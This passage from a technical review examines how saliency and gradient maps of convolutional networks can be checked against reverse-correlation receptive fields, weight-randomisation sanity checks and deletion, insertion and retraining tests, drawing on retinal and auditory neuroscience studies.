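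A network with frozen weights does not drift, as long as the experimenter switches off the operations meant for training. These include dropout, which sets random units to zero, and the training mode of batch normalisation, which rescales each activation using the other images in the batch.

Reverse correlation also assumes that the filter is the same for every image, every position in a layer and every set of stimuli. Convolutional networks can violate all three assumptions without changing over time.

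### A pixel whose effect changes sign

A ReLU network is linear only within regions of image space. Images that activate the same ReLUs share one linear function and therefore one gradient. Torop and colleagues describe these regions as convex polytopes that together fill the space. Crossing from one polytope to the next switches at least one ReLU, which can change the gradient.

Let $x_1$ be a pixel and $c$ its neighbour, and consider

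$$f = \max(0,\ x_1 + c) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + c - 1)$$

With $x_1 = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3$, only the first ReLU is on, so brightening pixel 1 raises the response with a slope of $+1$. With $c = 1.3$, both ReLUs are on, and the slope is $1 - 2 = -1$. The response is 0.5 in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show that the pixel's effect has reversed.

With Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to both pixels around mid-grey, the slope is $+1$ for 26.0 per cent of the noise images, $-1$ for 24.0 per cent and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.02. The STA estimates this average, so it makes the pixel look irrelevant, although the pixel affects the response in half of the images. The score would reach twice its sampling error only after about 3,000 noise images.

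This unit has a single filter, $(1,1)$, whose effect changes only in sign. Max pooling also changes the filter's shape. The gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is $(1,0)$ when pixel 1 is brighter and $(0,1)$ when pixel 2 is brighter. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is not the gradient at any image where the two pixels differ in brightness. If an experimenter used this STA as the reference, a gradient map that correctly marked only pixel 1 would score lower for omitting pixel 2.

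### How fast gradients decorrelate with depth

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how much gradients vary between inputs in networks with random weights. Their simplest network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and they computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

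A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose each image switches on half of the ReLUs in each layer, and any two images share a quarter of the layer's ReLUs. At each layer, only half of the paths active for the first image remain active for the second. After $L$ layers, the two images share a fraction $1/2^L$ of their active paths. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

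Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. In these residual networks the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, or 0.06 after ten layers. If the network also uses batch normalisation, the correlation falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. For such a network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down by a factor of ten.

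These correlations limit how closely an STA can match a gradient map. If the gradients for two images typically have a correlation of $\rho$, the average gradient over many images is about $\sqrt\rho$ times as long as a single gradient, and its correlation with a single gradient is also about $\sqrt\rho$. That correlation is 0.03 for the ten-layer network without skip connections, so even with unlimited noise images, its STA would look almost nothing like the gradient map of any one image.

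Balduzzi and colleagues found the same trend in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, using batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs. The similarities between the gradients of different photographs soon disappeared as depth increased in networks without skip connections, but were still visible at 50 layers in the residual networks.

All of this describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The calculation also assumes that each ReLU is on for half of all inputs and on for both inputs in a quarter of pairs, which held on average in their networks with batch normalisation. Without it, the ReLUs in very deep layers tended to be on for every input or off for every input, which makes a network more nearly linear. A photograph and a slightly noisy copy will share far more active paths than two unrelated photographs. So $1/2^L$ is a poor estimate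 of the correlation in a trained classifier, but the correlation is easy to measure by computing gradients at a few hundred photographs.

### Retinal cells that reverse their preference

An experiment on the retina is the closest anyone has come to testing a gradient map against measured receptive fields. Goldin and colleagues flashed natural images for 300 milliseconds each onto isolated retinas of mice and axolotls and recorded from ganglion cells. They chose seven or eight of the images for mice and four for axolotls, and showed each one many times, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. For each image, they computed an STA from the checkerboards alone. This local STA shows how the cell responds to small changes in that image.

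For about 86 per cent of mouse cells and 83 per cent of axolotl cells, all the local STAs agreed with the ordinary STA measured with full-strength checkerboards. In the remaining cells, brightening the receptive field increased firing for one image and decreased it for another. Some local STAs also moved from one image to the next.

Goldin and colleagues then fitted a linear-nonlinear model and a two-layer convolutional network with four kernels to the responses to 2,910 images without checkerboards. For the reversing cells in mice, the network explained 60 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to new images, compared with 43 per cent for the linear-nonlinear model. In axolotls the figures were 73 and 48 per cent. They also kept the images used for the local STAs out of the training set and computed each model's gradient at those images. The network's gradients changed sign where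 the measured maps did. Over 57 maps from mice and 26 from axolotls, its gradients correlated with the measured maps significantly better than the linear-nonlinear filters did.

The match is evidence that the network had captured how these cells respond to small changes, because the measured maps came from living cells and the network had never been trained on a checkerboard. But the match covers only a field's location, size and sign, not its fine structure, because Goldin and colleagues blurred each measured map and fitted a single Gaussian to it before computing the correlation. The linear-nonlinear model was also a weak baseline, because its filter cannot change sign and they had selected cells that do. The experiment also tested the fitted network more than it tested gradient maps. A gradient is an exact derivative of its network whether or not the network resembles a cell, so a mismatch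 would have been evidence against the fitted network.

The reversals also followed a rule. A cell that measures local contrast fires more when a bright region gets brighter or a dark region gets darker, so its gradient is positive on bright regions and negative on dark ones. Its map can therefore change sign from image to image even though the cell always computes the same thing. A formula based on the squared difference between each pixel and a fixed grey explained 79 per cent of the variance in the fitted network's responses for mouse cells. In a further experiment, 57 per cent of the reversing cells reliably changed sign when black and white were swapped in photographs.

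The fitted network produced reversals by combining kernels that prefer light with kernels that prefer dark. To test whether the retina does the same, Goldin and colleagues used a drug to block the pathway that responds to light increases. In reversing cells, only 4 per cent of the local STAs that favoured brightening survived, as the network had predicted. But only 26 per cent of those that favoured darkening survived, which they attribute to the cells' loss of sensitivity over the long recording. The difference between the two survival rates is still statistically significant, but the drift in sensitivity made the test of context harder to interpret than it would be in a network.

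Testing on a handful of images can miss many reversals. The fitted network predicted that 54 per cent of the modelled mouse cells and 66 per cent of the axolotl cells would reverse for some of the 2,910 images. If that is right, a unit whose gradient keeps the same sign over eight photographs may still reverse on another.

A receptive field can also move. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, added several hundred noise patterns to a half-dark, half-bright disc. The fields of horizontal cells, which pool signals from the cones, shifted towards the dark half, and ganglion cells behaved similarly. Cones are more sensitive in the dark half because they adapt to the local light level. Weakening the noise there and strengthening it in the bright half to compensate removed most of the shift. The field therefore moved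 mainly because the strength of its inputs changed, not because the cell had switched to different cones. A local map of a network unit could move for a similar reason if an early layer responds more steeply in one part of the image.

### A receptive field that changes during speech

In hearing research, *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) treats a network's gradient as a receptive field that changes from moment to moment. The researchers recorded from the auditory cortex of five epilepsy patients as they listened to 30 minutes of stories. For each of 97 recording sites, they fitted a convolutional ReLU network to predict its activity from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound. The networks predicted activity better than a single linear filter at 87 of the sites, and explained 10 percentage points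 more of the variance on average.

Some gradients kept their shape but changed in strength, some kept their shape but responded to sounds further in the past as time went on, and some changed shape. Keshishian and colleagues grouped each site's gradients by shape after correcting for the shifts in time, and found a single main group at 84.9 per cent of sites. One shape is therefore a reasonable summary for most sites, though a few needed as many as six. The average gradient closely resembled the ordinary linear filter, but less so at sites with more varied gradients.

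To estimate uncertainty, they trained 20 networks per site, leaving out a different twentieth of the data each time, and kept only values whose sign agreed in at least 19 networks. This shows the gradients are stable across fits, but all 20 networks could share the same error. Unlike Goldin and colleagues, they did not measure local receptive fields in the brain, so the gradients are evidence about the cortex only as far as the networks model it well.

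### Borders, padding and stride

Experimenters who map one unit per channel, as Csikor and colleagues did, assume that the channel's other units have the same receptive field at different positions. This assumption also lets experimenters use fewer noise images, because each image supplies a different window to every unit in the channel. Zero padding makes the assumption false near the border, even in a network with no ReLUs.

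In a one-dimensional example, two layers each add a zero at both ends of their input and apply the kernel $(1,1,1)$. A second-layer unit in the middle has the filter $(1,2,3,2,1)$. The first unit in the row has weights of $(2,2,1)$ on the first three pixels, rather than the $(3,2,1)$ that would result from cutting the filter off at the border, because a zero replaces a first-layer unit that would have received pixel 1. For a uniform image of brightness 1, the second-layer responses from the edge inward are 5, 8, 9, 9 and so on, so a unit's response depends on how near it is to the edge. Each further layer extends the effect one pixel inward.

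Trained networks contain a lot of position information. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small unpadded layer to predict a left-to-right brightness ramp from their features. On natural images, the rank correlation between the predicted and true ramps was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the same layer received the pixels directly. On white images, the correlations were 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. Since a white image looks the same everywhere, the position information must have come from the networks.

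Zero padding is probably the main reason the assumption fails. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that it adds more position information than padding with reflected, repeated or wrapped-around pixels. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) used constant inputs as a control. When the kernels had added constants, the network could determine positions only with zero padding, presumably because the other kinds extend a constant image with the same value. Position information survives global pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, because according to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) the network encodes it across channels. Class scores can therefore depend on position.

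A small but consistent change in a unit's filter would be enough to make position readable, so reading out position does not show how large the change is. *Mind the Pad* (2020) offers more direct evidence of harm, showing that uneven padding made the learned weights asymmetric and created blind spots where a detector missed small objects. Padding easily becomes uneven when a layer's stride is greater than 1. For example, suppose a kernel of width 3 and stride 2 crosses a row of 224 pixels with one zero added at each end. Its first window includes the zero on the left, but its last window covers pixels 222 to 224 and misses the zero on the right.

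Border units can also distort an analysis of a whole layer. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) grouped a network's units by their responses and found a group that responded strongly to every stimulus. These responses came from padding at the edges of the layer, and the group disappeared when the analysis included only central units. The paper still kept border units in its main analysis, on the grounds that padding is part of how the network normally operates. For the same reason, a saliency map that explains a class score has to include border units, even though leaving them out gives a cleaner account of a channel.

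In a shallow network, padding does not affect the central units. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) found that cropping five pixels from the output of an image-sharpening network was enough to remove the visible seams between tiles. A deep classifier may have no unaffected units. The receptive fields of VGG-16's last features are 212 pixels wide, nearly the width of the usual 224-pixel input, so almost all of them extend into the padding. The units' effective fields are smaller, which reduces the padding's influence, but the experimenter still needs to map each of these units at its own position.

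Stride breaks the symmetry in the interior as well. Moving an image by two pixels moves the outputs of a stride-2 layer by one position, but after a one-pixel move the kernel lands on different windows, and the outputs may not match the old ones at any position. Stride can also leave stripes in a gradient map. Suppose a kernel of three ones moves in steps of two, and the class score is the sum of the outputs. Every second pixel falls into two windows and the others into one, so the gradient runs 2, 1, 2, 1 across the image.

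*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) calls such patterns periodic artefacts. It attributes them to the zeros that backpropagation inserts at strided layers, which the kernel may then fill in unevenly. The word "artefact" is misleading if the map is meant to show the effect of each pixel. In this example, brightening every second pixel does raise the score twice as much as brightening the pixels between them, and an STA from white noise would have the same stripes.

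### From noise to photographs

An STA from Gaussian noise averages gradients over the noise images, so different noise can give a different filter for the same unit. For the two-pixel unit $f$ above, raising the contrast of the noise reverses the map, as the average slope falls from 0.48 at a noise standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.02 at 1 and −0.31 at 3.

Hearing researchers define a receptive field relative to a set of stimuli. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* defines it as the best linear approximation to a neuron's response within that set. The review *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex* cites several studies in which auditory neurons had different receptive fields for artificial and natural sounds.

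A neuron's spike-triggered average (STA) can differ between noise and natural stimuli even when its filter is fixed, because asymmetric natural stimuli can bias the STA. In a network, an experimenter can tell a changed filter from a biased STA by averaging the unit's gradients over photographs, which avoids the bias because it involves no regression. If this average differs from the average gradient over noise, the filter measured with noise does not hold for photographs. If the two averages agree but the whitened STA from photographs differs from both, the STA is probably biased.

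In the retinal data, most cells had local STAs around photographs that agreed with their ordinary checkerboard STA, which is fairly encouraging for transfer from white noise to photographs. But a ganglion cell is only a few steps from the photoreceptors, while a late unit in a classifier may depend on more than a dozen layers of ReLUs, and white noise and photographs are likely to activate different sets of them. For the reversing cells, even a linear-nonlinear model fitted to photographs explained less than half of the explainable variance, so better stimuli would not have made one filter sufficient.

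### Mapping around each test image

The remedy is to centre the noise on each test image, as Goldin and colleagues did. In a network this gives the same map as SmoothGrad, and it works only if the noise is narrow enough. For the unit $f$, the average slope for pixel 1 is as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Around $x_1 = 0.2$, $c = 0.3$ | Around $x_1 = 0.2$, $c = 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
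| 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.42 |

With the widest noise, the map around the first image has the wrong sign for that image, because many of the noisy copies have both ReLUs on. More samples would not correct this, because they only bring the estimate closer to a limit that depends on the shape and width of the noise, as *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows.

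For a full-size photograph, the noise has to be very weak to stay local. Torop and colleagues point out that when an image has many pixels, nearly all noisy copies lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the original. To keep the copies of a 224 by 224 colour photograph within a distance equal to the full range of one pixel value, $\sigma$ has to be about 0.0026 of that range, which is less than one step of 8-bit brightness.

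Such tiny changes have measurable effects in a network, but in the retina random variation in spiking would hide them. Goldin and colleagues looked for the weakest checkerboards that had a discernible effect, and chose 12.5 per cent of full strength for mice and 3.125 per cent for axolotls. Their local STAs therefore average over a wider neighbourhood than a network experiment requires.

The number of samples is a greater obstacle for networks. A clean full-size map of a linear unit requires about 15 million responses. A network requires that many for each photograph, so mapping 100 photographs takes about 1.5 billion. Backpropagation can supply the same local averages with far less computation, but then the reference map comes from the derivatives it was supposed to check.

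Local mapping also gives up the main attraction of a receptive field, a single picture of the unit's general behaviour. Comparing many local maps can restore some of this. Goldin and colleagues computed the fitted network's gradients at all 2,910 training images and found that two patterns per cell accounted for 87 per cent of their variation on average. They then plotted each image as a point according to how much of each pattern it contained, and drew its gradient as an arrow from that point. For reversing cells, the arrows pointed outwards from a centre, which is how they recognised the contrast computation. The method depends on the gradients varying in only a few directions, so two patterns would capture very little of the variation in a deep classifier with shattered gradients.

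## Tests that randomise the weights or delete pixels

Mapping a receptive field around every test photograph takes millions of responses per map. Two other kinds of test need less computation because they don't use a reference map. The experimenter can replace trained weights with random numbers and check whether the saliency map changes, or delete the pixels that the map scores highest and check whether the class score falls. These two tests often give conflicting results about which maps are good, most clearly for guided backpropagation.

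### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

If a map depends on what a network has learned, erasing the learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the weight test, they compute a map from the trained network, reset the output layer to random values and compute the map of the same image again. They then reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. Another version resets only one layer, to isolate that layer's effect on the map.

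They compared the maps before and after with four measures. The first two are Spearman's rank correlations, one on signed values and one on absolute values, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates summaries of edge direction. To calibrate the measures, they compared pure noise with the gradient maps of 50 images, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

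The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by the Grad-CAM map, did not. For one network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same after every weight had been reset.

For integrated gradients, the rank correlation of signed values between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks had been randomised. This is because integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its value, so black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. For the image $(0,0,5,5)$, average gradients of $(1,-2,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,-2,1)$ give the maps $(0,0,5,-5)$ and $(0,0,-10,5)$,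 which are nonzero at the same pixels but have opposite signs there.

The label test changes what the network learns instead of randomising its weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of them right, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

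A map that passes these tests depends on the weights or the labels, but it may still be incorrect. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient. For example, reversing every sign in a gradient map or shifting it ten pixels to the left makes it wrong, yet the altered map changes as much under randomisation as the original does. Failing is more informative, at least when the network's behaviour has changed, because a map that looks the same for a trained classifier and one that performs at chance can't explain why the trained one is right.

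### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at each ReLU on the way back. Take

$$S(x) = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$$

with both pixels bright. The gradient is $(1,-1)$. The signal that reaches the ReLU of pixel 2 is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and returns $(1,0)$, which misses a pixel that lowers the response. If we change the top weights from 1 and −1 to 7 and −0.2, the gradient becomes $(7,-0.2)$, but the guided map is still $(1,0)$ after rescaling. Only the signs of the top weights affect it.

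In a wide random network, even the signs of the weights hardly affect the guided backpropagation map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyse a layer of $N$ random Gaussian filters followed by ReLUs and a random output layer. An image patch $y$ activates the filters that have a positive dot product with it. Guided backpropagation takes the activated filters with positive output weights, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. The mirror-image argument that shows an STA converges to the filter also applies here, with images and filters exchanged. The parts of the filters perpendicular to $y$ cancel, leaving a multiple of $y$.

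When the filters are random, guided backpropagation recovers the image by averaging the filters that the image activates, much as reverse correlation recovers a filter by averaging the random images that activate it. The gradient adds up the same active filters, but their output weights have both signs and average to zero, so only noise remains.

The recovery is approximate. Every patch is recovered at the same overall strength, whatever its original strength, and because the number of filters, $N$, is finite, the result also contains stray patterns. For a patch of $p$ pixel values, the stray part is about $\pi\sqrt{p/N}$ times the size of the recovered part. Nie and colleagues tried a random network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to every pixel of a full-size colour photograph. The ratio was about 19, and the guided map was noise. They also tried 256 convolutional filters of 7 by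 7 pixels, and the map showed a recognisable cat. The ratio for one patch was about 2.4, but each pixel lies in about a dozen overlapping patches whose stray parts partly cancel. Small convolutional filters are therefore one reason guided maps look so good.

Training breaks the symmetry and turns the first-layer filters into edge detectors, so patches without edges tend to drop out of the map. Later layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights above it. Each additional group of trained convolutional layers cleaned the guided map further, but the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores, were trained or random. In another test, a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The alteration changed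 the gradient map considerably but barely changed the guided map.

So the guided map does depend on the early weights, which conflicts with the finding that it never changed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain part of the conflict in *When Explanations Lie*, where they confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. It is unclear whether the bug affected the X-ray example. Sixt and colleagues also found that resetting the last layer left the guided map unchanged, so the failure at the top of the network remains after the bug is corrected.

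They found similar failures in most other methods that alter backpropagation. One common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, then repeats this layer by layer. Each layer therefore multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

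turns $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(0.67,0.33)$ and $(0.33,0.67)$. After ten layers, both are $(0.5,0.5)$ to four decimal places, so the map no longer depends on which vector, and hence which class, the calculation started from. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of such matrices converge in this way under fairly mild conditions.

Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, over 200 images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that failed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. PatternAttribution failed, although Kindermans and colleagues had designed it to find the signal more accurately than the weights do. DeepLIFT passed because it lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard datasets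 have one labelled object per picture, so nobody needed a map for a different class.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the image-recovery argument to LRP and related methods. It shows that the argument holds for any random filters that point equally often in every direction, not only Gaussian ones. In VGG-16, Gaussian weights and weights spread evenly around a ring recovered the image about equally well. Weights with independent, uniformly distributed entries, which favour some directions, did much worse. Uniform noise biases an STA for the same reason.

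Their theory also predicts that some changes to the top layers should alter the maps. To test this, they set most of the weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional kernel. The maps lost much more of the image than they did under randomisation. Guided maps are therefore insensitive to replacing one dense set of top-layer weights with another, but not to every change in those weights.

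Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses in its decision, rather than importance scores. This reasonably describes the information that trained convolutional layers let through. It is less convincing as a description of the decision, because a random network has no learned decision to explain but still produces a map of nearly the whole image.

### How far the test can be trusted

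Even a correct gradient map of a random network can resemble the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a single convolutional filter whose ReLU outputs are summed. In one dimension, let the outputs be $\max(0,\ 2x_i - x_{i+1})$ and let the image be a row of dark pixels (0) followed by bright ones (1). The ReLUs are off in the dark part and on in the bright part. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 0 on dark pixels, 2 on the first bright pixel and 1 on the rest, so it marks the edge. The filter's weights are arbitrary, and the edge appears because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there. Some resemblance between the maps before and after randomisation is therefore normal.

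The test result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. A random network may give a map of the digit because it represents the image well, and a trained network may give the same map because the digit is the right answer. The saliency method then fails the test even though both maps are reasonable.

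One study used three tasks in which saliency maps for trained and random networks should differ. In the first, the network had to say whether a digit was complete, and half of the digits were missing their bottom half. In the second, some of the digit images also contained a rectangle or a circle, and one network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. The third task used photographs. Each input showed an image from one group of five ImageNet classes beside an image from another group, and a ResNet18 fine-tuned to name the one from the first group reached an accuracy of about 0.77. In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, both guided backpropagation and the gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

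The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can pass. It is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory, because training on a new task changes the convolutional filters that determine the guided map. Comparing two classes within one network is a harder test. Yona and Greenfeld compared separately trained networks, so their results support using guided maps to see which object a network relies on, but not why it preferred one class to another. They conclude that passing may be too weak a condition to separate good methods from bad ones.

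The similarity measures add a bias of their own. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examine the SSIM. It multiplies a factor that compares the average values of two patches $A$ and $B$ by a factor that compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the covariance is zero, this factor is close to zero and so is the whole index. A program that ignored the network and produced fresh noise every time would thus get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks are grainy and vary rapidly, so some of their good performance may come from the grain.

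Randomising the top of a network can also leave much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, randomising the layers above them can't make the class score depend on it, so a correct map must leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around a reset layer. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the top, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so a large change in the map would have been wrong. The LRP map barely changed.

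Large activations tend to stay influential even without skip connections. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times larger. Among random Gaussian weights that give the group with larger activations a positive total, the other group's total will exceed it at most 3 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues use this to explain why guided backpropagation and LRP maps keep their structure. Zheng and colleagues disagree, having got nearly the same maps when they propagated only the smallest tenth of the nonzero activations back from the higher layers. Their result is good evidence that large activations don't cause the maps' insensitivity, but randomising the weights may still preserve some of the network's behaviour.

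Ranking methods by how much their maps change when weights are randomised can be misleading. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports the rank correlation between maps made before and after resetting the network's last layer. The correlation was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for leave-one-out maps, which record how the output changes when each feature is missing. Leave-one-out is a form of occlusion and measures the network's output directly, so its higher correlation can't be due to independence from the weights.

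Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test for whether the weights have any effect on a map. They suggest comparing maps only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, or leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections, but admit that both repairs are hard to define for networks in general. Randomising from the bottom up might also work better, because it destroys the strong activations first. Zheng and colleagues mention a later proposal to reduce the effect of noise by sampling. This may remove some of the advantage of grainy maps, but the experimenter still has no standard for how much a correct map should change.

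### Networks that start from different weights

One possible standard is the difference between the maps of two networks that both perform well. Their gradient maps can differ just because training started from different random weights. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are equal in every training image, and a linear unit learns to output their common value. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do. Because the pixels are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step and so preserves the difference between them. Starting from $(0.9,-0.5)$, training ends at $(1.2,-0.2)$. Starting from $(-0.3,0.5)$, it ends at $(0.1,0.9)$.

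The two units respond identically to every training image, but their gradient maps differ on which pixel matters more and on the sign of pixel 2. Each map is correct for its own unit, and testing the units on an image with unequal pixels would confirm this.

If neither pixel tends to start with the larger weight, averaging the maps over many starting points gives $(0.5,0.5)$. The average gradient of several networks is the gradient of their average score, so this is a correct map of the ensemble. Averaging recovers the part of the map that the training images determine, but it also removes whatever is specific to one network, so the averaged map is less useful for debugging that network.

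Ye and Farnia found that the unsmoothed gradient maps of two ResNet50 networks shared about 57 pixels in 500, which gives some idea of how much maps differ between real classifiers. Some of the difference must come from training the networks on separate photographs. But if two good networks have such different maps, a low similarity between the maps of a trained network and a random one is weak evidence in favour of the gradient. Anyone running the randomisation test should also report the similarity between the maps of independently trained networks.

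### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests alter the image but not the trained network. The experimenter removes pixels from most to least salient and plots the class score after each step. This deletion curve should fall quickly if the map is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so it should rise quickly if the map is good. The area under either curve summarises the result.

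Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three classifiers. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients. This ranking is nearly the opposite of the randomisation result.

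Zheng and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation scores well because it assigns high values to pixels that feed many active units, so removing those pixels disrupts the decision. The blurring may also help, because it changes patches full of edges the most and guided backpropagation favours edges. Blurring removes texture but keeps the average colour, so a patch of plain sky hardly changes, and the test can't detect a classifier that relies on blue sky. An edge detector would be a useful control because it would show how well a map can score without any information about the network.

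Black patches remove the colour but add edges. Suppose the score for "clear sky" is $1 - |x_1 - x_2|$, which is highest when neighbouring pixels match. For the image $(1,1)$ the score is 1. Blackening pixel 2 lowers it to 0, and blackening pixel 1 as well brings it back to 1. The score falls only because the first patch creates an edge. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists unnatural altered images as a cause of implausible explanations from occlusion, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values). Deletion tests share this weakness. They may also favour occlusion and RISE maps made by blackening pixels, because those maps already measure how the score responds to blackened pixels.

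Negative scores also complicate insertion tests. For the earlier unit $x_1 - x_2$ and the image $(4,3)$, integrated gradients gave scores of +4 and −3, which correctly add up to the response of 1. Inserting the pixels in that order produces responses of 0, 4 and 1, so half of the image appears to support the response four times as well as the whole image. This overshoot increases the area under the curve and so improves the map's test result, even though the unit's output is accurate only after the second pixel is inserted.

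Zheng and colleagues fed the map itself back into the network as an image. They used guided backpropagation on a ResNet18 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92.47 per cent accuracy, and measured how closely the evidence for the decision from the map matched the evidence from the original photograph. The photographs fell into two groups, one with a close match and one without. Predictions were correct more often in the group with the close match, while the insertion score was only weakly related to correctness. The two scores evidently measure different things, even for the same maps. Neither result shows that the maps are accurate, because an easy photograph may both be classified correctly and keep much the same evidence when converted into a guided map.

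### Retraining after deletion

A network that has never seen a photograph with grey holes may misclassify one just because the holes are unfamiliar. To avoid this problem, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2018. They delete the highest-scoring pixels from the images and train a new network from scratch on what is left. A large fall in accuracy means that the deleted pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in this test, and both did worse than deleting pixels at random. ROAR therefore does not separate the methods that fail the randomisation test from those that pass, and its result for guided backpropagation conflicts with the good score that method got in Binder and colleagues' deletion test.

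Because ROAR retrains the network after deleting pixels, it is a better test of which pixels carry information in the dataset than of which pixels a particular network uses. The new network may use different pixels from the old one. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 always carry the same signal and the original network uses only pixel 1, so the correct map is $(1,0)$. After the experimenter deletes pixel 1 from every image and retrains, the new network uses pixel 2 and is just as accurate. ROAR therefore gives the correct map the same score as a map that marked an irrelevant pixel.

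The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, and a correct map marks the bar. Replacing the marked pixels with grey leaves a grey bar, and a new network can still recognise its direction. Accuracy does not fall, so the correct map scores no better than random deletion. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both tend to preserve an object's outline, which may partly explain why they scored below the random baseline.

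## Mapping units of trained networks with bars, gratings and occluders

A deletion test covers parts of an image, and the same procedure can map the receptive field of a unit inside the network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to measure how much of its theoretical receptive field a trained unit depends on.

### Occluders and the size of a field

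They compared two networks that shared an architecture close to AlexNet's. One was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene.

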